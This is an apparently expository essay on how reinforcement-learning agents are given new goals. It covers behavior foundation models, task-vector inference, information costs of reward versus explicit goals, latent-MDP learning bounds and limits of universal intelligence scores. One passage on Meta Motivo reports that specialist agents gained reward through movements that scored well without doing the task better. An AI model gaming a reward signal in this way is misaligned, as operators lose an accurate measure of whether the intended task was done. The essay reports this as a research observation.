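The value of an action is the expected visits to each state times the reward there, added up over all states. Substituting the two formulas turns this sum into F(s, a, z) · z. The policy π_z takes the action that maximizes this value, so it chooses the best action according to its own value function. If the approximation is exact, π_z is therefore optimal for r.

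Suppose the agent checks 1,000 states and finds a reward of 1 in two of them and 0 in the rest. Then z is the sum of those two states' embeddings divided by 1,000. The division doesn't matter because rescaling a reward doesn't change the best policy. If only one state has a reward, z is that state's embedding and the agent heads for it. An operator can also subtract the embeddings of states the agent should avoid.

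*Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) defines zero-shot reinforcement learning as training an agent without rewards so that it can then produce a good policy for any reward function with no more learning or planning. With good training data, forward-backward agents reached 85% of the performance of agents trained on the same data with the rewards included. Researchers now call such agents behavior foundation models.

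### Formulas, labels and trial and error

How the agent gets z depends on what the operator can provide.

- **A formula.** The operator writes the reward as a program, such as "1 if the left hand is above the head, otherwise 0". The agent runs it on stored states and averages the results, without taking any actions. Only this case is truly zero-shot, according to Touati and colleagues. The formula is really a goal description, since the environment never has to send a reward.
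- **Labeled samples.** The operator supplies a set of states with their rewards. This is easy in a simulator but expensive if a person has to judge each state from a camera image.
- **Acting.** Some rewards, such as a user's reactions or the price of electricity, become known only as things happen. The agent has to go and collect them.

The best-known example of the formula case is Meta Motivo, which controls a simulated human body. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, 2025) trained it with a forward-backward method that also pushes its movements to resemble those in about 29 hours of recorded human motion. An operator can give it a reward function, a pose to reach or a movement to imitate, and it converts any of these into a task vector.

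On 45 reward functions, Meta Motivo got 61% of the reward that specialist agents got after training from scratch on each one. A larger version got 72%. Meta Motivo took about 12 seconds to compute the vector and run an episode. Fifty people who compared videos judged that Meta Motivo and the specialists did the requested tasks about equally often, and found Meta Motivo's movements more human-like in 83% of cases. Some of the specialists' extra reward seems to have come from movements that scored well without doing the task any better.

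When given explicit goals as poses, the agent was still unreliable, reaching the target 48% of the time (66% for the larger version), compared with 98% for specialists.

For rewards that the agent has to collect by acting, Touati and Ollivier suggested exploring again for a while and averaging what it finds. Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, have the model choose its own experiments. Their method, OpTI-BFM, keeps a least-squares estimate ẑ of the task vector and a matrix V that records which features the agent has already observed. At each step, it picks the task vector z with the highest value of

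ψ(s, z) · ẑ + β‖ψ(s, z)‖_{V⁻¹}

The first term is the reward the agent expects from following π_z. The second term is larger if π_z would lead to features whose weights are still uncertain, and β sets how much this term counts. The agent therefore tries behaviors that might be very good and learns from the rewards whether they are.

After five episodes, or about 5,000 steps, OpTI-BFM performed as well on simulated walking and running tasks as an agent given a task vector computed from 50,000 labeled states. It needed a tenth of the labels because it chose which states to visit. The pretrained model already contained the necessary behaviors, so the agent only had to find the right task vector.

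Rupf and colleagues also changed the reward partway through an episode by gradually raising or lowering a walking robot's target speed. An agent that weighted all its observations equally had trouble adapting after 10,000 steps at the original speed. Giving less weight to older observations helped it keep up, but if it forgot too quickly, it never became certain enough and could settle on poor behavior.

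Random exploration might take a very long time to find a reward, and might also test things that the model can't act on. Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, point out that there is no reason to try different speeds if the model's features cover position but not speed. Their method is similar to OpTI-BFM, but they have tested it only in a 9-by-9 grid.

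### Being told versus working it out

Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, compared the two ways of giving an agent its goal on nine simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, using the same kind of learned features for both. An agent that received the goal explicitly succeeded 37.7% of the time. An agent that inferred a task vector from labeled rewards succeeded 31.1% of the time using least squares and 39.1% using a better inference method.

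Least squares does badly when rewards are rare because it gives every state's error equal weight. If 99% of states have no reward, it can have a small average error and still predict less reward for the rewarded states than for some of the others. The new method starts from the least-squares answer, then adjusts the vector to raise the predictions for high-reward states above the rest. This takes about a second or less of computation and no additional experience.

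Results on individual tasks differed from the average. Inferring the goal from reward worked particularly well for several navigation tasks, while being given the goal worked better for some manipulation tasks, including one with two cubes. Still, most of the initial disadvantage of learning from reward came from a poor method of converting reward samples into a goal input, and a better method removed it.

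### Where the conversion fails

A task vector can't represent every reward. If the kitchen robot has no feature for noise and the operator starts penalizing noise, no weights can represent that penalty. Least squares may attribute the penalty to electricity use if the noisy appliances also use the most power, and the robot will then avoid a silent electric oven. If noise is uncorrelated with all the features, the penalty has no effect on the weights.

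Learned features have the same problem. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) proved in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact forward-backward representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are combinations of state and action. A maze with 1,000 cells and four actions would need 4,000, and a robot with continuous movements would need infinitely many. With fewer dimensions, the predicted values for some rewards can be arbitrarily far off.

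That is a worst case, and the rewards people want may be much easier to represent. Touati and Ollivier handled navigation tasks using about 100 dimensions. According to *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025), fitting the reward to the features gives the best average performance if rewards are like white noise, with no pattern from one state to the next. The fitting is therefore a form of Bayesian task inference. Its prior is odd, though, because few operators want rewards like that.

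More features don't necessarily help. In one maze, Tu and colleagues found that least squares succeeded 74.3% of the time with 50 features and 9.2% with 500, using the same number of reward samples. Their own method still succeeded 79.6% of the time with 500.

The other main failure involves states missing from the training data. An agent that has never seen the pantry has no reliable embedding for it and hasn't learned how to get there, so a reward in the pantry produces a poor vector and a poor policy. Meta Motivo has trouble with movements on the ground, which are far from most of its recorded human motion.

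Sometimes the model has learned a suitable behavior but the conversion doesn't find it. In *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025) started from the inferred vector and searched for a better one by acting and observing the real reward. This improved performance by 10–40% within a few tens of episodes without changing the policy's parameters. When they retrained the humanoid's whole network instead, it quickly lost its existing skills. But their most reliable search method must return the simulator to earlier states, which isn't possible in a real kitchen. Tu and colleagues gave the search methods 20 episodes on their own navigation and manipulation tasks, and neither improved on the least-squares vector it started from.

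### Asking for an amount of reward

Return-conditioned agents, such as those trained with Schmidhuber's upside-down reinforcement learning (2019) and the decision transformer of Chen and colleagues (2021), take the total reward the operator wants as their goal input. They learn from recorded episodes which actions tend to come before a given total. A decision transformer subtracts each reward it earns from this input, so if the operator asks for 10 and the agent earns 3, the next input is 7.

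This number specifies how much reward the agent should get, but not what earns it. If training rewarded only coins, an operator who asks for 10 instead of 5 may get more coins, but can't use the number to send the agent to the exit. Tirinzoni and colleagues note that agents trained to imitate recorded behavior in this way have difficulty with unfamiliar tasks.

### What remains of the contrast

These hybrids show that reward and goal inputs are different ways of giving an agent an objective, and that the agent can use the same policy for both. We can call OpTI-BFM a reward-inferring agent if we mean the whole system, which takes in rewards, or a goal-conditioned agent if we mean only the policy inside it, which takes a task vector and needs no reward input.

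Giving the goal as an input and giving it through reward still differ in what the operator has to do and how quickly the agent responds. A new task vector changes the agent's behavior at the next step, whereas OpTI-BFM needed about five episodes to work out a new reward, even with a pretrained model. Converting reward into a task vector also limits which goals reward can convey. AIXI can consider any computable reward, but a hybrid with 100 features can represent only rewards that are weighted sums of those features.

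Providing a goal input is sometimes no easier than providing reward. The kitchen robot's three weights have obvious meanings, but nobody could write by hand a task vector for "crawl" made of 100 learned numbers. The operator would have to show the agent a crawling pose, write a reward formula, or reward the agent when it crawls. The system would then compute the vector from that.

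## What each route costs

Different ways of giving an agent a new goal use different resources, such as the operator's effort or the agent's trials. To compare them, we need to define retargeting cost.

Suppose the operator switches an agent to a new goal g. Let V(g) be the reward per episode that the agent can now expect on g, and let V_best(g) be the most the same system could reach on g by any of the three routes, including retraining. The retargeting cost of g is everything the operator and the agent spend before

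V(g) ≥ V_best(g) − ε

where ε is the shortfall the operator is willing to accept.

The definition compares the agent with its own best performance so that skill doesn't count as ease of retargeting. A mediocre chess program that adopts a new rule as soon as it reads it has a lower retargeting cost than a brilliant one that needs a month of training. The definition includes the words "by any of the three routes" to cover systems like Shah's tic-tac-toe table player, which ignores both written rules and prizes. Under this definition, the table player's cost is infinite through a goal input or observed reward, but finite through retraining. If those words were left out, its cost would be zero, because it would already be performing at its best in the reversed game.

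The choice of ε can greatly change the number of trials the agent needs. In the noisy corridor, the good end gives a reward 80% of the time and the other end 20%. After one visit, the agent is 80% sure which end is good and can expect a reward of 0.68 per episode, which is 0.12 below the best possible. It therefore needs one trial if the operator accepts ε = 0.12, and three if the operator wants ε = 0.07.

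The cost comes in several currencies:

- Bits are the length of the goal description.
- Trials are the episodes or actions the agent uses to find out what the goal is.
- Lost reward is the sum of V_best(g) − V(g) over the episodes in which the agent is still adapting.
- Computation includes planning, updating beliefs and converting reward samples into a task vector.
- Retraining takes data, machine time and labor, and can damage skills the agent already had.

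These can't be converted into one another at a fixed rate. A trial takes almost no resources in a simulator but a great many with a surgical robot, so two operators could disagree about which of two agents is easier to retarget and both be right.

### One prize in 1,024 boxes

Suppose an agent knows that one of 1,024 numbered boxes holds a prize, but not which one. The operator can name the box in 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The agent can then open the right box on its first try.

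If the agent learns only from success or failure, it has to open boxes until it finds the prize. The prize is equally likely to turn up on any opening from the first to the 1,024th, so the agent needs (1 + 1,024)/2 = 512.5 openings on average. If it can open one box per episode and the prize is worth 1, it loses an average of 511.5 in reward before its first success. An operator who moves the prize every 100 episodes will usually move it before the agent finds it.

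The essay *bits per sample* gives formulas for how much an agent learns in each case. If an answer has probability p, being told it provides −log₂ p bits, which is 10 bits for p = 1/1,024. Finding out only whether a guess was right provides, on average, at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. For the first box, that is about 0.011 bits, because the agent was already almost certain that the box would be empty. Later openings are more informative, and when two boxes remain, opening one provides a full bit. By the end of the search, the agent has acquired the same 10 bits that the operator could have sent, at an average of about 0.02 bits per opening.

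The gap widens with the number of boxes. Doubling the number adds one bit to the description but doubles the average search.

A more informative reward can greatly reduce the number of openings the agent needs. If the boxes are in a row, each reward could also show whether the agent is "warmer" (closer to the prize than at its previous opening) or "colder" (farther away). The agent opens box 1 and then box 1,024. If the reward shows "warmer", the prize is in the upper half, so the agent opens box 513 next, and the reward shows which half of the remaining boxes holds the prize. After a "colder", the agent may have to use an opening to return to the edge of the remaining boxes, but it never needs more than 20 openings in total. If the reward shows the exact distance to the prize, the agent needs at most two.

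| What the agent receives | Openings, including the one that finds the prize |
|---|---|
| The number of the box | 1 |
| Success or failure | 512.5 on average |
| Warmer or colder | At most 20 |
| Exact distance | At most 2 |

This assumes that the agent can interpret "warmer" and "colder" and that something can compute the reward. A program that reports the distance to the prize must already contain the prize's location. An operator who can write that program could send the agent the number instead, provided the agent can read numbers. Graded reward is more useful to an operator who can judge progress without knowing the answer, like the one who rates melodies.

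The 10-bit description also requires the operator and the agent to already share a numbering of the boxes. Otherwise, the operator would have to describe the box some other way or teach the agent the numbers first.

### Learning to handle goals that stay hidden

The agent in the box example starts knowing that exactly one box holds a prize. An agent that doesn't know what the possible goals are has to discover them as well, which can take far more exploration.

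In *RL for Latent MDPs*, Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021) studied an agent that faces one of M decision processes, chosen at random at the start of each episode. The processes all have the same S states and A actions, and the agent isn't told which one it faces. It has to learn a policy that does well on average, including how to react to early clues about which process it is in.

They proved that in the worst case this takes a number of episodes exponential in M. Their abstract gives the bound as Ω((SA)^M), where Ω means "at least some constant times". For 10 states, 4 actions and 5 contexts, ignoring constants, that would be 40⁵ = 102,400,000 episodes. But the theorem itself gives

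Ω((SA/M)^M / ε²)

which, ignoring constants and the ε² term, is 8⁵ = 32,768. If the agent sees the context at the start of each episode, it has M ordinary problems to learn separately. By the same rough count, these need about MSA = 200 episodes. The theorem therefore supports a gap of about 160 times, and the abstract's version a gap of about 500,000 times.

The proof uses a problem like a combination lock. One sequence of M actions earns a reward, and only in one of the contexts. Every other sequence earns nothing and gives no clue about how close it was. An agent that can't see the context can't work out the combination one action at a time, so it has to try whole sequences.

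Showing the agent a label for the context at the end of each episode is enough to avoid the exponential scaling. The label comes too late to help in that episode, but it lets the agent assign its observations to the right context and build a model of each one. Kwon and colleagues proved that the total reward lost by such an agent grows at most in proportion to HS√(MAN), ignoring logarithmic factors, where H is the length of an episode and N is the total number of actions taken. In simulations with 7 contexts, 15 states and 3 actions, the agent learned the optimal policy when it got these late labels, but settled on a worse one when it had to guess them from a poor initial model.

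An operator can supply goal labels during training and still get an agent that works from reward alone. Humplik and colleagues did this by training a belief network on the correct answers.

### When only the reward differs

In a latent MDP, the contexts can differ both in how the world works and in the reward. Retargeting usually changes only the reward. Researchers call this case a reward-mixing MDP, and it is still hard to learn.

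Suppose two boxes each contain a reward in half of all episodes. In one version of the problem, exactly one box has a reward in each episode. In another, either both do or neither does. An agent that records only how often each box has a reward can't distinguish the two versions. But if the first box it opens is empty, it should open the other only in the version where exactly one has a reward. To learn which version it is in, it has to open both boxes in the same episode and see how their rewards are related.

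With S states and A actions, there are about S²A² such pairs. Kwon, Caramanis and colleagues (2021) proved in *Reinforcement Learning in Reward-Mixing MDPs* that learning with two hidden reward functions takes on the order of S²A²/ε² episodes in the worst case. They also gave a method for which the number of episodes grows at that same rate in S and A. For 10 states and 4 actions, S²A² is 1,600, while two ordinary problems of that size need about 80 by the same rough count.

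With more contexts, the agent may have to learn how rewards are related across three, four or more places. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Mixing MDPs with a Few Latent Contexts are Learnable*, proved a lower bound of

(SA)^Ω(√M) / ε²

episodes. The exponent grows at least in proportion to √M, but the bound leaves the constant open, so we can't calculate a figure for five contexts. Their own method has an exponent of min(2M − 1, H), which leaves a wide gap between what is known to be necessary and what is known to be enough.

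Two conditions make the problem much easier. If each context gives fixed rewards instead of random ones, the exponent falls to the order of log M. If episodes are long enough for the agent to visit everything many times, it can identify the context within a single episode and sort its experience by context. Episodes in many practical tasks are too short for this. For example, a website may have only a few clicks from which to learn what a visitor wants.

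All these bounds apply to learning a policy across tasks, not to adapting to each new goal. Once an agent knows the five contexts, it only has to identify the current one, which takes log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information. The bounds also describe the worst problems of each kind, so a particular set of hidden goals could be easy to learn, especially if every action gives a clue about which goal applies.

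An agent can still need a lot of computation after training. Kwon and colleagues cite a proof that finding exactly optimal behavior in a latent MDP is PSPACE-hard, even with a complete description of every context. No known algorithm solves all such problems efficiently, though standard planning methods are efficient when the agent can see the context.

### Exploring before the goal arrives

An agent can also do most of its trials before anyone chooses a goal. Jin and colleagues (2020) formalized this idea in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*. The agent first explores for some number of episodes without receiving any reward. It is then given a reward function and must compute a nearly optimal policy from the data it has already collected, even though an adversary may have chosen the function to be as difficult as possible. The operator runs the trials once, and each later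 goal requires only a description and some computation.

To prepare for any possible reward, the agent has to visit every part of the world it can reach with reasonable probability. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) does this by reducing the error in the estimated value of every policy under every reward function.

Preparing an agent for every goal takes more episodes than preparing it for one. According to *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the best earlier method needs a number of episodes that grows roughly with S²A, where S is the number of states and A is the number of actions, ignoring episode length and the required accuracy. For 10 states and 4 actions, S²A is 400, compared with a figure of about 40 for a single ordinary problem. If the agent needs to handle only N possible reward functions, the number of episodes grows with SA log N, so going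 from 1,000 candidates to 1,000,000 only doubles it.

Jin and colleagues also considered agents that have to observe their rewards. They wrote that learning the reward is "typically not the statistical barrier", because an agent that has explored thoroughly enough to learn how the world works has also observed enough rewards to learn what is rewarded.

The apparent conflict with the bounds for hidden contexts comes from a difference in how long a goal lasts. Jin and colleagues assume a fixed reward function, so the agent can combine evidence from every episode. In a reward-mixing MDP, the reward function may change before the agent has learned it.

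Even when a goal lasts, their remark applies mainly to the first goal. An agent that knows its way around all 1,024 boxes can use a new description immediately. If it has to learn from success or failure where the prize has moved, it must start opening boxes again, and knowing the room doesn't shorten the search.

### Two experiments that tried both routes

In theory, it is better to tell the agent its goal, but the agent also has to learn to use that information. Two experiments with explicit goals had disappointing results.

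*XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) introduces a grid world with millions of tasks. In one, the agent has to put a blue pyramid next to a purple square, which turns the two into a red circle, and then put the red circle next to a green one. Putting the purple square next to a yellow circle instead makes the task impossible for the rest of that attempt. The objects start in random places on every attempt, but the rules and the goal stay the same.

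The main experiments used an RL² agent, which learns from its rewards through memory. It wasn't told the rules or the goal, and it got 25 attempts at each of 4,096 test tasks. Its scores were far from optimal, especially at the 20th percentile, the score it fell below on a fifth of the tasks. On the most varied set of tasks, its scores stayed poor even after a trillion training steps.

In an appendix experiment, Nikulin and colleagues gave an agent the rules and the goal as inputs, which was all the information it needed to plan a solution. They trained it on 65,536 tasks and tested it on 1,024 new ones. The agent solved simple tasks, though not optimally, but it couldn't turn the description into the right actions on harder ones, and its 20th-percentile score was near zero.

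These results don't show which route is better. The agents trained and were tested on different numbers of tasks, and the agent that had to infer the goal was scored over 25 attempts. The other agent received the rules as well as the goal, so even a large advantage wouldn't have shown how much the goal description helped.

In the second experiment, the agent without a goal input did much better. *Self-Improving Skill Learning for Robust Skill-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Bae and colleagues, 2025) introduced SISL, an agent that infers its task from rewards. It builds its behavior from short sequences of movements, called skills, which it first learns from recordings and then improves by practising. For comparison, Lee and colleagues trained an agent that was given its target location and used hindsight experience replay, Andrychowicz and colleagues' relabelling method.

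| Environment | Given the goal | SISL, inferring the task |
|---|---|---|
| Maze2D, a point moving through a maze | 0.37 | 0.87–0.99 |
| AntMaze, a four-legged robot in a maze | 0.00 | 0.41–0.82 |

The ranges cover recordings with different amounts of noise. In AntMaze, the agent knew where to go but never got there.

Lee and colleagues offered this only as a reference point. SISL had recordings and ready-made skills, which the other agent lacked. But the other agent trained directly on the test tasks, while SISL trained on different tasks and then adapted. The result is good evidence that pretrained skills can matter more than knowing the goal when rewards are rare and the route is long. It doesn't show how well an agent would do with both.

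A clean comparison would give two agents the same skills, training tasks and amount of practice, and tell only one of them the goal. The comparison by Tu and colleagues comes closer, since both agents used the same kind of learned features. The two routes performed about equally well there, but the reward-inferring agent received labeled rewards, so the comparison leaves out the exploration needed to find them.

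### How much retraining conveys

Retraining also uses reward, so the formulas from the box example apply to it. When a trainer scores a language model's answer as right or wrong, the score provides at most one bit of information, and it provides that much only if the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1% or 99%, it provides about 0.08 bits.

Toby Ord (2025), in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, compared this with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Ord estimated that each token provides up to 16 bits early in pretraining and about 3 bits later on. A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it gets a score. An agent working on a long task may write more than a million, in which case reinforcement learning would provide less than a millionth of a bit per token.

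*LoRA Without Regret*, from Thinking Machines Lab, tested a consequence of this. If reinforcement learning conveys so little, the change it makes to a model should fit in a small number of parameters. The researchers used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small add-on. In one run on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, the scores could have conveyed at most 320,000 bits. The smallest standard add-on for the model had 3 million parameters, and training it worked as well as training the whole model.

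In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 numbers, 26 bytes in total, in a model with about 7 billion parameters. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 numbers on worked solutions raised it only to 83%.

These 26 bytes are 208 bits, about the length of a short phrase. To find them, the training run went through 7,500 problems three times with four attempts per problem each time, or 90,000 scored attempts in total. As with the boxes, finding a short answer took a long search. The numbers are also meaningless without the base model and the fixed random matrices that translate them into changes to the model's parameters, just as a box number is meaningless unless you know how the boxes are numbered.

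The model probably needed so little because it already knew most of the mathematics. Morris and colleagues suggest that it may have seen similar problems in pretraining, and it scored 88% before this training under a different test procedure. On six harder sets of problems, training 13 numbers still raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, and training all the parameters raised it to 55.2%.

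Ord acknowledged that counting bits gives only a ceiling on what a model can learn, and that some bits are far more useful than others. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) builds its reply on the second point. Most of the information in a text is about its exact wording, while a score is only about whether the model succeeded. The essay points out that training a model to copy its own successful answers uses far more bits per answer than reinforcement learning, yet usually works less well. It also describes models that went from barely managing a task to doing it almost perfectly in a few hundred to a few thousand training steps.

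But this works only if the model is already close to the new behavior. Reinforcement learning couldn't teach a model a language from scratch, because a random model would almost never write anything worth rewarding. A model that succeeds at a new goal once in 1,024 attempts is in much the same position as the agent with the boxes, and the trainer may have to run a thousand long attempts per success.

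Partial credit can help here as well. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes training a model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions using a search tool. One version got a reward only for exactly correct answers, and two others also got credit for partly correct ones. On average, the three raised accuracy from 9.2% to between 27.1% and 30.7%. The version without partial credit came last in each of three repetitions, even though the test counted only exact answers. This may be because the training method learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same question, and there are none if every attempt scores zero. The experiment didn't test this explanation, and it covered only one model and one set of training questions.

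### When a goal input pays for itself

A goal input makes each new goal cheap, but someone first has to train the agent to use it. Let T be the extra cost of that training compared with the alternative. Let c_G be the cost of each new goal with a goal input, and c_R the cost of each new goal through reward or retraining. If all three are in the same currency and c_R is larger than c_G, the goal input pays for itself after n new goals, where

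n > T / (c_R − c_G)

Suppose it takes a million openings to teach an agent to read box numbers. Giving it the goal as an input then saves an average of 511.5 openings per goal compared with learning from success or failure, so the total saved exceeds a million after 1,956 goals. Compared with learning from warmer-or-colder rewards, it saves at most 19 openings per goal, so the total takes at least 52,632 goals to exceed a million.

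T can also be negative, which means the agent with a goal input needs less training even before the operator first changes the goal. In the worst case for five hidden contexts, training an agent that can't see the context takes on the order of 32,768 episodes, compared with 200 for one that can. By contrast, the agent that received the rules in XLand-MiniGrid failed many harder tasks after training on 65,536 tasks. For those harder tasks, c_G was effectively infinite, so no number of new goals would have made up for the training.

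The same formula applies to other ways of making an agent flexible. Nikulin and colleagues note that a single training run of Ada, an agent that adapts to new tasks about as fast as people do, took five weeks. If training a specialist took one day per task and Ada's adaptation time were negligible, Ada would save time from the 36th task onwards.

Whether a goal counts as new depends on what the agent keeps. An agent that infers its goal from reward and then clears its memory incurs c_R every time the goal changes, even if it has pursued the same goal before. With retraining, the operator can save the result. Thinking Machines Lab notes that one server can hold many LoRA add-ons for the same model and use them side by side. The operator can therefore train the model once per goal and return to that goal later by selecting its add-on, so the choice of add-on works as a goal input for every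 goal the model has already been trained on.

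## Can equal scores hide different retargeting costs?

Two agents can have the same universal intelligence score, Υ, even if one takes on a new objective at once and the other needs thousands of trials or never manages it. Υ reflects only some retargeting costs. For example, an agent that is slow to work out a new goal loses reward in the meantime, which lowers its Υ, so it has to earn more reward elsewhere to match a faster agent's score.

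### What a delay costs

Suppose an environment offers a reward of c₁ in the first round, c₂ in the second and so on, adding up to 1. An agent gets nothing for the d rounds it takes to discover the goal, and everything after that. Its value in this environment is then below 1 by

c₁ + c₂ + … + c_d

The loss depends on how the environment spreads its reward over time.

| How the reward is spread | Loss if d = 1 | Loss if d = 10 | Loss if d = 100 |
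|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every round | 0.5 | 0.999 | Almost 1 |
| Falls by 5% every round | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.994 |
| Proportional to 1/t² in round t | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.994 |
| Equal for 1,000 rounds | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

Legg and Hutter let each environment have its own reward schedule, so all of these schedules count towards Υ. The same ten-round delay can make an agent lose nearly all of its reward in one environment and 1% in another.

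An agent that starts slowly can also earn more reward in the long run. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to get 0.9 in every round with an explorer that averages 0.2 for 80 rounds and then gets 1 in every round. After 100 rounds, the quick agent has about 90 and the explorer has 36. After 640 rounds both have 576, and from then on the explorer is ahead. If the rewards are scaled down to fit the limit of 1, an environment that ends after exactly 640 rounds therefore gives both agents the same value, although the explorer took 80 rounds to adapt and the quick agent took hardly any.

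Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, pointed out that agents need time to learn an unfamiliar environment, so it might make sense to leave out the early rounds and measure how well they do later, or even in the limit. But speed of learning is also part of intelligence, and counting the early rounds rewards it. A score based only on the limit would ignore any finite delay in retargeting, so an agent that took a million rounds to notice a new goal could score as well as one that took two.

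Discounting raises a similar problem because it gives the least weight to the later rounds, when an agent has probably learned the most. For this reason, Legg and Veness (2011) did not use discounting in the practical test based on Υ that they built in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, where agents play randomly generated programs. Their trials have a fixed length and every round counts equally, as in the last row of the table.

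Υ doesn't account for computation or retraining. It depends only on π, the function that gives the agent's action for each history, so the amount of computation an agent uses doesn't affect its score. Retraining replaces π with another function, which has its own score. Shah's two tic-tac-toe players have the same π under the old rules, so they get the same score, even if an operator can redirect one much more easily than the other.

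This wouldn't trouble Legg and Hutter. The philosopher Ned Block objected to behavioral tests of intelligence by imagining a machine that passes the Turing test using only a huge table of answers. They replied that they "simply do not care" whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or such a table. That is reasonable for measuring performance, but an operator who later wants the agent to pursue a different goal has to care, because the agent's internal design determines how much work the change will take.

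### Building a tie

Agents that behave differently can also earn equal scores. This is easy to arrange in a single deterministic environment, meaning one with no randomness. If we run a deterministic agent there once and record its actions, a playback agent that repeats them and ignores its observations will earn exactly the same reward. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) proves this and concludes that no single deterministic environment is a good measure of intelligence. If the operator moves the prize, the original agent may adapt, but the playback agent will keep going to the old place.

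Υ has some protection against playback, since no fixed list of actions works in many different environments. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Du and colleagues, 2023) helps explain why by proving that, up to a constant factor, Υ equals the expected reward in a single environment. This environment behaves as if it secretly drew a computable environment at the start, with simpler ones more likely. The draw is a hidden context that fixes both the world and the goal. Υ measures how well an agent does on average without being told the draw, so it doesn't show which draws the agent handled well.

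A bad reference machine can remove this protection. For any environment μ and any small ε, Hibbard constructed a machine on which every agent's score satisfies

½V(π, μ) ≤ Υ(π) < ½V(π, μ) + ε

On this machine the program for μ is a single bit, and all other programs are so long that their total weight is less than ε. If μ is deterministic, an adaptable agent and its playback copy have the same V(π, μ), so their scores differ by less than ε. Nobody would choose this machine for a fair test, but it meets the formal requirements.

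Flipping a coin produces exact ties on any machine. Suppose an agent flips a biased coin before its first move, then acts as agent A for the whole run with probability w and as agent B otherwise. In each environment, its expected reward is the weighted average of theirs. Υ is a weighted sum of these expected rewards, so

Υ(mixture) = wΥ(A) + (1 − w)Υ(B)

By choosing w, we can give the mixture any score between those of A and B.

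Suppose A adapts quickly to a new reward and scores 0.8. B adapts just as quickly but scores 0.4, because its faulty motor sometimes makes a random move. C is very skilled but slow to notice that its goal has changed, and scores 0.7. If w = ¾, the mixture of A and B scores ¾ × 0.8 + ¼ × 0.4 = 0.7, the same as C. But the mixture adapts quickly whether the coin picks A or B, while C adapts slowly. B's faulty motor makes it less capable but not harder to retarget. Retargeting cost compares an agent with its own best performance, and B's best performance already includes the random moves, since retraining can't repair a motor.

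These scores are invented, since nobody can compute Υ. But the construction works for any slow agent whose score lies between those of two quick ones.

In Legg and Hutter's framework an agent is only a function of its history, so it can't record how the coin landed. Alexander and colleagues showed that it can instead use its past actions to calculate how likely each result is. Suppose A goes up 80% of the time, B goes up 20% of the time, and the coin is fair. The mixture first goes up with probability 0.5. If it did go up, there is an 80% chance that it is acting as A, so it goes up again with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If it keeps updating this way, it produces every history exactly as often as an agent that flipped a coin and remembered the result.

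Some scores may be impossible for a deterministic agent. Leike and Hutter describe a machine that gives 99.9% of the weight to an environment where the first action leads either to maximum reward forever or to no reward forever. A deterministic agent therefore scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001. Flipping a fair coin to choose between a high-scoring agent and a low-scoring one gives a score close to ½.

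A mixture that picks one of two agents by coin flip can't score higher than the better agent, so it ties with AIXI only if both agents do. Any agent that ties with AIXI must always choose actions that are best under AIXI's equation, at least in situations it can reach. To get the highest possible score, an agent must therefore infer goals from reward as well as the score's weights require. Agents that score slightly lower can vary more in this ability.

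### Hiding failures at complicated goals

Since the value of an environment is never more than 1, failing in it completely costs an agent at most the environment's weight, 2^(−K(μ)). Failing in every environment with a complexity above k bits costs at most

T(k) = Σ_{K(μ) > k} 2^(−K(μ))

The weights of all environments sum to at most 1, so T(k) shrinks to zero as k grows. Hibbard observed that, for any machine, a finite number of environments therefore determine all but an arbitrarily small part of an agent's score.

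One agent that could exploit this is a version of AIXI whose hypotheses include only environments of up to k bits. No agent, including the real AIXI, has a higher weighted total in those environments, so this version's score is within T(k) of the maximum even if it gets nothing anywhere else. If the world takes 100 bits to describe and k is 150, the agent can consider goals that take up to about 50 more bits. If an operator rewards a more complicated goal, none of the agent's hypotheses match it, and the agent may never learn what the operator wants.

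Many useful goals are complicated in this sense. Packing a suitcase for a particular person depends on what that person owns, where they are going and what they hate to be without. Specifying the result to a machine that knows only the physics of suitcases might take thousands of bits. If one goal takes 1,000 bits more to describe than another, its weight is smaller by a factor of about 10³⁰¹, so no measurement of Υ could detect that an agent had failed at it.

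Environments more complex than a few dozen bits can also matter to the score, because there are many environments at each level of complexity and T(k) therefore shrinks more slowly than 2^(−k). As a simplified example, suppose that all the environments of complexity n together have a weight of 1/(n(n + 1)). An extra bit still halves the weight of a single environment, but T(k) is now 1/(k + 1). To keep the possible loss to 1%, k has to be 99, and to keep it to 0.1%, k has to be 999. The real T(k) eventually shrinks more slowly than this, and no program can compute it. So an agent can fail at every goal above some level of complexity and still score near the maximum, but we don't know what that level is.

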